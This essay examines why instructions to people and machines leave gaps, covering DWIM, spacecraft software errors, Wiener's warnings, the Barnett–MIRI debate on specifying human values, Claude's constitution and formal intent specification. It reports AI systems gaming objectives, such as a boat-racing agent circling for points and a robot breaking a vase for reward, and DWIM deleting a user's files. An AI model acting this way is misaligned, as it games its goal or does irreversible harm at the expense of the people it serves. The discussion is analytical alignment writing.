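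The result of 60 out of 61 overstates the prototype's ability, because Balzer and colleagues had extended it whenever a new example exposed a problem. They warned readers not to assume that it would cope with further examples of the same difficulty. They also typed in the English with brackets to mark its structure. Still, the prototype did fill real gaps, and it could sometimes detect one that it couldn't fill. In its other test, a description of how to schedule a satellite channel, it detected a gap because the original manual had never explained how to calculate the length of each transmission.

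### Software that guessed

Warren Teitelman had already written software that guessed what programmers meant when they made mistakes. He called it DWIM, for "do what I mean", and it became part of the Interlisp programming system. According to *Automatic Error Correction*, the chapter on DWIM in the Interlisp manual, another programmer could correct a surprisingly large share of users' errors "without any information about the purpose of the program". DWIM was designed to correct such errors, including misspellings and certain mistakes with brackets.

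When a program ran into a word it didn't recognise, DWIM compared the word with a list of words the user often typed and chose the closest match, based on the number of differences and the length of the word. If two words were equally close, DWIM chose neither. CONZ, for example, could be a slip for either CONS or COND, both Interlisp functions.

The manual illustrates this with a user who writes a short factorial program. He misspells two names and twice forgets to hold the shift key, typing an 8 and a 9 instead of brackets. He also types one bracket too many. When he asks for the factorial of 3, DWIM makes five corrections while the program runs, and the program returns 6.

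DWIM's designers had a good argument that its guesses were safe. The program had already hit an error, so the user would have had to step in anyway. If DWIM guessed wrong, the user could undo the change and correct the mistake by hand. According to a footnote in the manual, the one exception would be a wrong guess that starts to destroy information before the user can interrupt it, which had not yet happened.

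An accident of the kind the footnote allowed for apparently happened later. The story appears in *DWIM*, an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang. Teitelman had added a DWIM feature to the program that read users' commands at Xerox PARC, a research centre. A colleague who wanted to free some disk space typed `delete *$` to delete his backup files, whose names all ended in a dollar sign. He had no backup files, so DWIM interpreted this as `delete *`, which covers every file, and began to delete everything on the disk. He stopped it after losing about half a dozen files. The entry passes on programmers' lore, so retelling may have embellished the details.

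DWIM guessed wrong because it treated a valid command as a mistake. If someone asks for all the backups to be deleted and there are none, the job is already done. An office junior who is told to shred the old drafts, and finds none, doesn't shred everything else in the cabinet. In a passage that appears in The Daily Omnivore's *Do What I Mean* (2012), Teitelman and his colleague Larry Masinter later described DWIM as a design philosophy in which systems should make reasonable interpretations of input they did not recognise. But whether an interpretation is reasonable often depends on what the user is trying to do, and DWIM didn't have that information.

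### What spacecraft programmers were not told

In most software, any common sense has to come from the people who write it, and they may lack information too. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, Lutz (1993) studied 87 errors in the software for the Voyager spacecraft and 122 in the software for Galileo. All were found during late testing and had potentially significant or catastrophic effects. For each error, she asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake had caused the fault, and what flaw in the development process had made that mistake more likely.

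In about half the cases (52 per cent on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo), the software had the function it needed, but the function did the wrong thing. In others, an operation was missing, often a check that incoming data made sense. Both kinds of fault arose mainly because developers did not recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of this sort, the requirement was missing from the specification.

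The missing checks are like the missing rule about negative fines. A person who reads an impossible temperature from a dial will usually suspect the dial, but a program will use the number unless somebody has programmed a check. Glass (1981), in *Persistent Software Errors*, had found a similar pattern in problem reports from large software projects. Most errors that survived until late in development came from omitted logic, where the code was simpler than the problem required.

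Both studies show that omissions matter a great deal when a computer does the work. But the specifications went first to human programmers, so many of Lutz's cases involve people who received incomplete instructions and did not fill the gaps. Some of these programmers lacked documentation of how the hardware behaved, which nobody learns from everyday life. Because the cases are all errors, they don't show how many other omissions programmers silently corrected.

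Lutz recommended formal specifications in addition to ordinary language. She also recommended more informal conversation between teams, because faults in the connections between parts of the system came overwhelmingly from misunderstandings between teams. Neither remedy would have completed the requirements at the start. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that engineers on spacecraft and other complicated systems continue to discover requirements after the system is in use.

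### Machines that pursue goals

An ordinary program follows steps that somebody has written. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener was concerned with machines that develop their own strategies. His main example was a machine that played checkers. It reviewed past games and adjusted the weight it gave each feature of a position, such as the number of pieces each side had left. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

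Nobody can check the steps of such a machine in advance, so a great deal depends on the goal. Wiener imagines an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagines a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

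Wiener compares these machines to the literal-minded magic of fairy tales. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son at work. Wiener expects similar disappointments in real life whenever "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" try to cooperate without fully communicating the purpose.

He also limits his warning to machines that people can't effectively interrupt, because they act too fast and their actions can't be undone. With such machines, he writes, we had better be sure that the purpose in the machine is the one "which we really desire". By contrast, a homeowner who sees her builder tiling the wrong wall can tell him to stop, so explaining the job badly does less harm.

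Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a famous checkers program, replied in *Science* later the same year. He denied that a machine is like a genie or has a will of its own. He argued that any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied. But the problem of the bottle factory remains, because if nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, somebody has to put in the fact that the owner wants to sell the bottles.

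Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, extended the comparison with magic in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagines a device that brings about whatever outcome its user describes. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be far away from it. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The user could add that she must be alive, but she might then survive with terrible injuries, and any further condition would still allow other bad outcomes. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless the device already shares the user's whole judgement about what matters. A firefighter given the same request would not need to be told that she should come out alive.

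Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes the problem as one of optimisation. If a system can affect n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push some of the others to extreme values, because even a slight gain on the objective outweighs any loss in a variable the objective leaves out. A system whose only objective is to reduce an office's heating bill will turn off the heating all winter, whereas an office manager given the same objective will turn it down a little and close the windows.

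In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave, rather than machines given a longer list of variables. Such a machine would have a reason to ask before turning off the heating and to let someone turn it back on.

OpenAI's boat-racing system is a real example of an objective that left something out. Its designers assumed that a high score would mean a good race, but the system found a lagoon where the same three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there for points without ever finishing. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. The designers hadn't specified that the aim of a race is to finish, which most children would know without being told.

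### The robot, the worker and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the two kinds of recipient most directly, using an example adapted from an earlier paper on accidents in AI. A robot learns to move boxes across an empty room and receives a reward for each box. When it starts work, there is a vase of water in its path. Its reward function doesn't include vases, so it goes straight ahead and knocks the vase over.

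In an invented example, a direct trip takes the robot 20 seconds and a trip round the vase takes 25, so it can move 180 boxes an hour by the direct route and 144 by the detour. If it earns one point per box, it loses 36 points an hour by avoiding the vase and none by breaking it.

In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example, a human worker hired on the same terms walks round the vase because law and custom add implied terms to her written agreement, including one that she shouldn't break the client's property. If she expects the damages, lost work and embarrassment from breaking the vase to be as bad for her as carrying 50 fewer boxes, an hour on the direct route is worth 130 boxes to her and an hour on the detour is worth 144.

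A designer could try to copy this by deducting 50 points for a broken vase. That works for a one-hour shift, but over two hours the direct route earns 360 − 50 = 310 points and the detour only 288, so the robot breaks the vase. The designer would have to choose a penalty that works for every length of shift, and then do the same for the cat and the laptop cable. The worker doesn't need these penalties, because the worker knows that a longer shift doesn't justify breaking the vase.

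Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible would not be enough either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody minds if the vase breaks. But the vase may also be sacred, and the patients may believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. The worker deals with such cases by predicting what people around her would condemn. People usually call this common sense, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield specify that it is common sense about which actions society will punish. When she can't tell, she can ask a lawyer or leave the matter to a court.

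The implied terms also protect the worker. If the principal locks her out of the building, custom does not oblige her to finish the job. Both sides know roughly what the unwritten terms are, so they can safely sign an agreement that leaves most things out.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that contracts and reward functions have gaps for largely the same reasons. But they too distinguish the worker from the robot, because the worker can use the customs and institutions around her to fill the gaps in her instructions and the robot can't.

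### Formal notation or a substitute for custom

The vase example is poor evidence that machines need formal specifications, because the robot already had one in its reward function, which gave an exact score for everything it did. The function left out the same thing as the worker's contract, and stating the goal in symbols did not fill the gap. The same is true of the boat example. Both machines lacked a substitute for the shared custom that fills such gaps for people.

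With an ordinary program, somebody has to produce formal instructions because the computer can't run anything else, but it need not be the person who wants the work done. The librarian explains her rule in English and the programmer writes the formula. Balzer and colleagues' prototype took over a small part of the programmer's job, and a coding agent now takes over much more of it. Computers did bring a need for formal instructions, but it doesn't follow that every principal has to write them.

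A defender of formal notation could reply that a substitute for custom is only a guess, and that guesses can go badly wrong, as DWIM's did. A formula at least gives people something definite to check, but this helps only in the cases the formula covers. Someone could check the robot's reward function line by line and find no error, because it has no term for the vase.

If shared custom is what matters, the line between people and machines is also less sharp than this view suggests. Wiener warned about parties foreign to each other, and people can be foreign to each other too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that their worker and her employer have not lived cut off from other people. The Voyager and Galileo programmers had ordinary common sense, but they still needed somebody to write down how another team's hardware behaved. The computer may just have been the most foreign recipient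 of instructions that people had yet dealt with. How often people needed full instructions before computers depends on what employers and clients actually told them.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into a machine would be as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms vary so much from place to place and from case to case. They want machines that can work out the norms for themselves, as people do from an early age. They cite experiments in which very young children criticised others for breaking the rules of a game that the children had only just learned. By the age of three, children also understand that a rule can apply in one setting and not in another.

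This is different from learning what the principal prefers. A principal in a hurry might be happy for the robot to knock over his neighbour's vase, but the neighbour would still have been wronged.

Knowing the norms would not be enough either. A worker who knew that everyone would condemn her, but didn't care, might still take the direct route. People face fines, dismissal and the loss of friends, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that such penalties would transfer easily to a machine. They suggest a counterpart to guilt, in which the system counts a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge its action wrong. If that loss were large enough and the prediction correct, the robot would go round the vase even if nobody had mentioned the vase.

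## The view that understanding language removes the requirement

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted machines that could work out a community's norms for themselves. The view in this section is that language models have largely done this, and that only an earlier kind of machine needed full and formal instructions.

The library program paid a borrower for bringing a book back early because it had only the programmer's formula to go on. A language model can also draw on what it learned from an enormous amount of text in which people charge, dispute and waive fines. If the librarian describes her rule in English, the model will probably assume without being told, as the new assistant did, that an early return costs nothing.

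This argument doesn't require the model to guess perfectly, since people given a task don't either. People stop explaining a task when they think the other person can probably manage the rest. If a language model can manage about as much as a new colleague, the person delegating to it can stop explaining at about the same point. Formal notation then becomes optional again, as it was for Vieta and Leibniz.

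### Barnett's argument

The fullest statement of this case concerns AI safety. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) asked what GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, implied for the warnings of three people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They were Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined the wish-granting device that blew up a building, and his colleagues Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger.

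Barnett distinguishes understanding what people value from specifying it. An AI that merely understands might lie about what it knows, or say nothing. To have specified human values, in his sense, people need a function they can consult that rates how good an outcome is, roughly as an ordinary person would.

His distinction is easier to see in symbols. Let V(o) be how good a person would judge an outcome o to be. Specifying values means producing a function W that anyone can consult and for which

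W(o) ≈ V(o).

Getting a system to care about those values means making it choose the action whose outcome scores highest on W. A system could answer questions about W very well and still choose its actions by some other score, U.

According to Barnett, MIRI said that both jobs would be hard. He quotes a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps going until it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" by the standards of fiction about AI, and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things he cared about. Barnett also cites MIRI's technical agenda from the same year, in which MIRI considered it implausible, if not impossible, to write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks.

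GPT-4 seemed to do much better than the broom. Barnett says it showed common sense, answered ethical questions reasonably, and generally did what its users intended rather than what they literally said. He expected its successors to judge outcomes about as well as people do. Developers could then ask these models whether an outcome was good or bad, and use their answers as W.

He concludes that specifying human values looks easier than MIRI had suggested, so its researchers should become more hopeful about alignment, though he doesn't say by how much. He thinks the complexity of human values shows only that a machine has to learn them, because nobody could write them all down. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about anyone's values, and he doesn't think the problem of specifying them is completely solved.

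Someone might object that ordinary human judgement is too low a standard for a very powerful machine. Barnett answers that Yudkowsky's essay set that standard. In its example, the user of a wish-granting device fails to convey judgements already in his head, and any ordinary person would know not to blow up the building with the user's mother inside.

### The genie knows, but doesn't care

The main reply predates GPT-4. Soares (2015) wrote in *The Value Learning Problem* that a system clever enough to work out what its makers intended "is not compelled to act accordingly". He points out that people don't give up contraceptives when they learn that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction. He warns against treating natural selection as a person with intentions, but the example still shows that someone can fully understand what a process was "for" without wanting to serve it.

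Bensinger had summed up the argument in 2013 as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". He was answering Richard Loosemore, who thought that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a permanent dopamine drip would be too confused to be dangerous. Bensinger agreed that a dangerous machine would know the difference but denied that knowing would change what it pursued. Programmers have to give the machine its goals at the start, when it is still too simple to understand an instruction like "be friendly". By the time it understands the instruction, it already has other goals and no reason to replace them.

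Barnett points out that Bensinger's genie follows the objective it was given too exactly and ignores only what its makers meant by it, so it is closer to the opposite of a machine that disobeys orders. Bensinger mostly accepted this reading. He added that he had written the essay before joining MIRI and now doubted one of its assumptions, that people could write such a machine's goals by hand.

With language models, developers also don't have to set a system's goals before it understands English. GPT-4 could make sense of "be friendly" while its developers could still retrain it or switch it off.

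That is real progress on the problem Bensinger described. In a separate exchange, one of Barnett's critics agreed that general knowledge arriving before the ability to pursue long-term goals was probably good news. But a developer who can explain a goal to a machine still has to get the machine to adopt it.

### What the two sides disagree about

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He had stressed how complicated human wishes are because an AI's preferences have to capture them. Capturing them in its predictions, he said, is much easier and isn't enough. He compared GPT-4's progress to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need bearings but was never held back by a lack of good ones.

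In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note on this misreading to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He pointed out that the device in the story isn't an AI and has no English interface. Its user enters the wish with a photograph and a distance measurement.

Barnett protested that Yudkowsky was answering somebody else. He had written several times that MIRI never expected AI to misunderstand people. By the end of the discussion, the positions were roughly these:

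| Claim about AI | What Barnett thinks MIRI said | What MIRI's researchers say they said |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence would fail to understand human values | Never said it | Never said it |
| Making an AI pursue human values would be hard | Said it | Said it |
| Producing a function that people can consult, and that matches ordinary judgement, would be hard and important | Said it | Meant something else: getting values into the AI's goals, in a form that holds up when it pursues them very hard |

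Only the last row is in dispute, and the old texts partly support each side. In the abstract of his 2015 report, Soares warned of a poor fit between "human intentions and formal specification", which sounds like Barnett's version. In his reply, Soares instead quoted a line from the abstract of a later version, about machines that understand their designers and still don't act as intended. But he had also made that point in the introduction to the 2015 report. Bensinger conceded that MIRI had used the phrase "value specification" in a needlessly confusing way.

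Later in the 2015 report, Soares imagines a system that learns values from labelled examples and asks its operators about anything the examples leave open. It might spend a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about hills before it asks whether the happy, human-shaped things it is meant to produce need brains. He suggests that a system with a good enough model of people could already work out which question mattered, but that it would be hard to get the system to use this information in exactly the right way. Language models seem to supply the model of people that Soares had in mind, so Barnett has a point about progress. However, Soares had already said that the difficulty would remain even with such a model.

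### Is an average person's judgement enough?

Bensinger also asked what Barnett's function would add, since an AI system could already consult human values by asking a human. Another participant compared the proposal to dialling a random number and asking whoever answered what was good. Defenders replied that a stranger on the telephone is slow and lacks context, whereas a language model can be part of the system and follow every step of its reasoning. This is a strong reply for ordinary delegation, because a homeowner can't supervise a builder all day, and much of a good builder's value is that the homeowner doesn't need to.

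Soares worried instead about finding a description of what people want that stays good when a powerful system pursues it as far as possible. He said this was the hard part, and that the difficulty had never been in knowing to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre.

Suppose a system compares 10,000 plans for curing a disease, and a language model scores each from 0 to 10. The model's scores match human judgement on all but ten plans. Those ten would be disastrous, but they are so unlike anything in the model's training that it gives each a 10. The best plan that people would endorse scores 9. Someone who checks plans at random will find a serious mistake about once in a thousand tries and may conclude that the model is an excellent judge. But if the system carries out the highest-scoring plan, it will always choose one of the ten disasters.

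Barnett asked Soares to name something in this area that people could do but models would not be able to do by, say, 2028. Soares suggested a test, which he admitted was only loosely related, in which developers would train a model only on text written up to 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect the model to invent the indirect answers that some safety researchers have proposed, such as having the machine work out what people would want after careful reflection.

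Most delegated work doesn't involve searching through thousands of strange plans. An AI agent that tidies a spreadsheet will usually do something a person might have done, and average human judgement is mostly sufficient for such tasks. Soares's objection is strongest when a system optimises hard against a score, as the boat-racing system did.

Other people in the discussion questioned whether "knowing" and "caring" can be separated so clearly in a language model. One asked how anybody could tell that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and had none of its own, since nobody had looked inside and found the difference. Barnett stressed that GPT-4 both understood people's instructions and carried them out. Vojta Kovarik, who sided with MIRI, was willing to grant that current models care about their users' preferences, but he doubted that the caring was robust. It might exist alongside other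 aims, extend wrongly to new situations, or fail when the system became much more capable. He said he would be more hopeful if developers could, without adding separate filters, build models that nobody could trick into breaking their rules.

GPT-4 could do little on tasks that required many steps, so it gave Barnett's side almost no evidence about capable systems acting alone. He predicted that somewhat larger and more independent models would remain about as willing to accept correction. A model's understanding of English can't settle that prediction, because the prediction is about how models will behave.

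### Instructions written for a reader

In his 2013 essay, Bensinger said that nobody could simply tell a machine to become friendly, because the instruction would have to be written as code and there was "no ghost in the machine" to understand it. Developers can now do something close to this by having a model judge answers against principles written in English, then training on those judgements.

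Anthropic has written out much of what it intends for its Claude models in prose. It published its first "constitution" for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), Anthropic made the change partly because Claude had struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations. When an instruction didn't specify how to answer a certain prompt, the model could get it wrong. The old document was underspecified, and Anthropic did not respond by trying to list every case.

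The new constitution is still long. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new constitution*, puts it at over 35,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is probably more than 25,000 English words. He writes that it first became public in late 2025, when Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long description of its own values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used this text in training. It wasn't part of the instructions that Anthropic supplies at the start of a conversation.

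Unlike a manager's brief for a week's work, Anthropic's constitution for Claude is meant to shape how Claude handles requests that Anthropic will never see. Training still depends on a numerical score, but the people deciding what Claude should be like have been able to write much of their answer in ordinary English.

They also rely on the reader to know what the English means. Anthropic's *Claude’s constitution* applies words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" to Claude because the company expects the model's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, given how much human text it was trained on. A programmer in 1979 could not have put "wisdom" in a specification without defining it. Askell and Carlsmith, the constitution's main writers, also credit several Claude models as contributors, so the recipient of the instructions helped to draft them.

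In *Claude's new constitution*, the post that introduced the document, Anthropic says it doesn't rely mainly on rules because they can work badly in situations nobody anticipated, or when a model follows them too rigidly. It says it doesn't intend the constitution as a rigid legal document. This is much the same problem as the robot and the vase, and Anthropic's answer is also to rely on a recipient that can judge cases the instructions don't cover.

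Anthropic still uses some fixed rules. Fortune (2026) reports that the constitution keeps some hard constraints, including one against ever giving meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks. The company seems to want judgement for most requests and a firm limit where a single mistake could kill many people. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline models, and says that some models built for specialised uses don't fully fit it.

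### Prose rules need interpreting too

Even that firm limit contains a word that calls for judgement, "meaningful". Suppose a student asks how anthrax spores survive for years in soil. Two careful readers who understand English and accept the rule could still disagree about whether answering would break it. One might say that textbook biology, which farmers and vets need to know, is not "meaningful" assistance with an attack. The other might say that an attacker would want to know exactly that.

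Almost every principle worth writing down, including "be honest" and "avoid harm", is ambiguous by the test that Yang and colleagues apply to programming requests. A developer can make such principles longer and add examples, but the added text also needs interpreting.

Formal notation would remove this kind of disagreement. If a program refused every message containing the word "anthrax", every computer would apply the rule the same way. But it would also turn away the vet, and it would let through anyone who described the bacterium without naming it. The program would repeat these mistakes because a formal rule, unlike prose, leaves no room to judge which messages should count.

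Defenders of the view can fairly say that none of this is unique to machines. People have always argued over what written rules mean, and courts exist partly to settle those arguments. If language models interpret rules about as well as people do, a developer who writes rules in prose is in the same position as lawmakers and employers.

That reply leaves out two differences. The first is scale. If reasonable readers would disagree about only one request in 100,000, a manager with a small team might never meet such a case, but a service that handled 100 million requests a day would meet a thousand. The second is that disputes between people tend to surface. A tenant who thinks the landlord has misread the lease can say so, and a judge may eventually decide. When a model interprets a principle in the middle of a conversation, its developer usually isn't there, and the user may not know that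 the principle exists.

Barnett's standard doesn't remove the difficulty either. He asks for a function about as good as an ordinary person's judgement, but ordinary people disagree. Two functions could both meet his standard and give opposite answers to the anthrax question. Someone has to choose between them, and that choice is part of what the principal wants.

### What no longer needs saying

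The view is right that a principal no longer needs formal notation to get work started. She can describe a task in ordinary language and have a machine carry it out, without a programmer to translate. She may still want a formal condition to check the result.

It also shows that a machine can act sensibly without instructions for every case. This matters most for gaps in the instructions that nearly anyone could fill. Nobody has to tell a language model that a rescued mother should be alive, or that a library shouldn't pay people to return books. These gaps made computers seem so foreign, and general knowledge of people is the right way to fill them.

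Many other gaps in real work are missing facts. A language model cannot tell from its knowledge of human values whether a list with duplicates in it holds newsletter addresses or serial numbers. It is in the same position as the Voyager and Galileo programmers, who needed facts about the hardware that common sense could not supply. It has to find the missing fact, ask for it, or guess.

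## The view that formal statements matter more because AI work goes unread

A wrong guess does the most harm when nobody notices it. If an employee keeps one copy of each duplicated entry when her manager wanted none, the manager may see the mistake when he looks at the list. An AI agent can make the same guess in several thousand lines of code that nobody will read. Lahiri, who works at Microsoft Research, thinks this makes formal statements of intention more necessary than they used to be.

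O'Reilly agrees with Mollick that the problem is old, and says that the gap between what people mean and what programs do has always plagued software engineering. In his account, AI has changed people's chance of catching a misunderstanding afterwards. For years, he says, software teams discovered what a specification was missing through human friction, such as when a reviewer noticed an odd case or a senior engineer explained in one meeting after another what nobody had written down. A coding agent can turn a vague idea into a plausible system before any of that happens.

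### Code that people have no time to read

Lahiri's first reason is speed. Programmers usually submit a change as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the change becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Some companies have deliberately given up human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

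The researchers who followed the first company found no sudden drop in quality. Its developers each submitted 1.8 times as many pull requests as before, but only 1.4 times as many that undid an earlier change. That is reassuring about mistakes people notice, but if a program kept one copy of each serial number when its user wanted none, the mistake would not show up in these figures until somebody looked.

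Reviewers of open-source AI research software also seem to be reading less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that they now write about half as many comments per thousand lines as they did in early 2024. They also review pull requests with traces of AI use less often than those without, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

Still, "unread" is too strong for much of this work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that 9 of 13 experienced developers carefully reviewed every change while researchers watched. Lahiri's description better fits "vibe coding", in which people describe a program and accept what the AI system writes. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 sources written by or about vibe coders, found that they often skipped testing or left it to the AI system.

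### Code that looks right whether or not it is

Lahiri's second reason is that mistakes in AI-written code are hard to see. A language model produces code that resembles working code, so the result usually runs and often passes a few tests even when it does the wrong thing.

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, give an example from server administration. The task was to set a named value in a file where each line has the form "key=value". A correct program looks for a line that starts with "key=" and replaces it. Some generated programs looked for a line that starts with "key", without the equals sign, so they could overwrite a different setting called "keys". To catch this, a reviewer has to spot one missing character and realise why it matters.

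If Lahiri is right about both, hiring a few more reviewers won't help much. He wants AI systems to help translate what the user means into conditions a computer can check, which he calls intent formalization.

### From a single test to a proof

A user who asks for a program to "remove duplicates" may want every number that appears more than once removed entirely. The simplest formal specification of this is a test requiring that [1,2,3,2,4] give [1,3,4]. The test rules out a program that keeps one copy of each number, but a program that only deletes 2s would pass.

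Lahiri also gives a condition that applies to any list. If count(x) is the number of times x occurs in the original list, the condition has two parts:

- for every x in the result, count(x) = 1
- every x in the original list with count(x) = 1 is also in the result.

The first part requires every number in the result to have appeared only once in the original. It rejects [1,2,3,4], because 2 appeared twice. The second part requires the result to include every number that appeared only once, so it rejects [1,3]. Without the second part, a program could pass by always returning an empty list.

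A programmer can put this condition into the program as a code contract. The check works even on lists nobody thought to test, but it slows the program slightly and finds a mistake only when it occurs. If that is too late, the programmer can write the condition in a language such as Dafny and have a verifier try to prove it before the program runs. This usually takes more work, and the verifier sometimes fails to prove true statements.

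Lahiri uses 3DGen to illustrate the special-purpose languages at the far end of his range. In this system, AI agents translate the English documents that define network messages into a language for describing data formats. Another program then turns each description into code that reads the messages, with a proof that the code matches the description. 3DGen has done this for 20 standard formats. The proof doesn't cover the translation from English, so 3DGen also generates tests to help find mistakes there.

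Lahiri doesn't think every project needs a proof. He recommends starting with a few tests where a request is most likely to have two meanings, and doing more only where failure would have serious consequences.

### How a specification can be wrong

Even the two-part condition for "remove duplicates" accepts [4,3,1], which has lost the original order, and [1,1,3,4], which contains a duplicate that the program added. A user would probably object to the second.

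Lahiri judges a specification by whether it is sound, meaning it does not reject correct behaviour, and complete, meaning it rejects incorrect behaviour. A condition that accepts everything is sound but useless, because it never rejects incorrect behaviour.

In Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, these properties become measurements. The method needs some inputs whose correct outputs are already known. A specification counts as sound if it accepts all of those correct outputs. The method then alters each output, for example by dropping a number from a list, and calculates

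completeness = altered outputs rejected / altered outputs tried.

One of the tasks was to find the elements that two lists have in common. GPT-4 had written a specification with two conditions: every number in the result must appear in both lists, and no number may appear in the result twice. Human experts had rated it "strong". For the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], the right answer is [4,5], and the specification accepts it. But it accepts other answers too:

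| Proposed result | GPT-4's specification | Corrected specification |
|---|---|---|
| [4,5] | accepts | accepts |
| [5,4] | accepts | accepts |
| [4] | accepts | rejects |
| [ ] (empty list) | accepts | rejects |
| [4,6] | rejects | rejects |

The empty list passes because it contains no number that could break either condition. GPT-4's specification required every number in the result to be in both lists, but didn't require the result to include every number the lists share. The correction changes "if" to "if and only if". The original specification scored 0.6 for completeness, so it accepted two in five of the altered answers.

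The method found two other specifications that experts had rated too highly. One, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, accepted any answer that was large enough. The method's results also matched the experts' judgment that GPT-4 had used the wrong meaning of "remove duplicates" by keeping one copy of each number.

Lahiri had checked only 64 of the 153 specifications when he published these results. The method also depends on the known outputs being correct, and three sets of them contained copying errors. In one, the formal specification was correct, but somebody had entered the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125 in the example meant to check it. His 2026 article describes such errors as faults in the specifications, but the earlier paper places them in the tests.

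### Asking the user about one case at a time

Somebody still has to supply the right answers. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped develop, asks the user for them while it writes the code. It has a language model write many versions of a program and many possible tests, then asks the user about the test that divides the versions most evenly.

Suppose a model writes ten versions of "remove duplicates". Six keep one copy of each number, and four drop repeated numbers entirely. If TiCoder asks whether [1,2,3,2,4] should give [1,3,4], a "yes" eliminates the six and a "no" eliminates the four, so the user settles the ambiguity without having to notice it first. Asking about [1,2,3] would not help, because all ten versions return the same list.

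In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested TiCoder, a tool that proposes tests for the user to approve or reject, with 15 programmers. Each did three short tasks, looking for the correct program, if there was one, among five taken from GPT-3.5's suggestions or the benchmark's own solutions. They judged the code correctly 40 per cent of the time without TiCoder and 84 per cent of the time when they first approved or rejected two tests. They also reported less mental effort with TiCoder, and the extra questions didn't make them noticeably slower.

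The result is encouraging but narrow. Lahiri's 2026 article calls the participants professional developers, although the original paper lists nine of the fifteen as academics. The researchers chose the programs and tests in advance so that correct answers would eliminate one or two bad programs. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from having fewer programs to read. Unlike in ordinary work, the participants couldn't edit the code or change the request.

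In another version of TiCoder, users had to supply the correct output themselves. They scored 64 per cent, and the difference from working without TiCoder was not statistically significant. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw that answer approved it. When the researchers hid it, half the participants answered 3. Fakhoury and colleagues add that people might also have approved a 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. If the user gives a wrong answer, TiCoder throws away every correct program.

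They also ran a larger test in which the answers came from the benchmark's own solution instead of a user. On a set of short Python exercises, one answer raised the share of correct programs written by one version of GPT-4 from 67 to 82 per cent. Real users would do worse, since they make mistakes.

### Conditions that caught real bugs

Programmers often describe what code should do in a comment next to it, but the computer ignores comments. Endres and colleagues asked language models to turn such comments into conditions that a computer can check, using Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. For one bug, the comment gave the number of characters to display per line, but the code sometimes produced longer lines. GPT-4 wrote a condition that no line may be longer than that, which exposed the bug.

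The models wrote ten conditions for each piece of buggy code. A bug counted as caught if at least one condition failed on the buggy code and passed all the tests on the repaired code. Across two models and two ways of prompting them, the conditions caught 64 of 525 bugs, or about 12 per cent. The best single combination of model and prompt caught 47, or 9 per cent.

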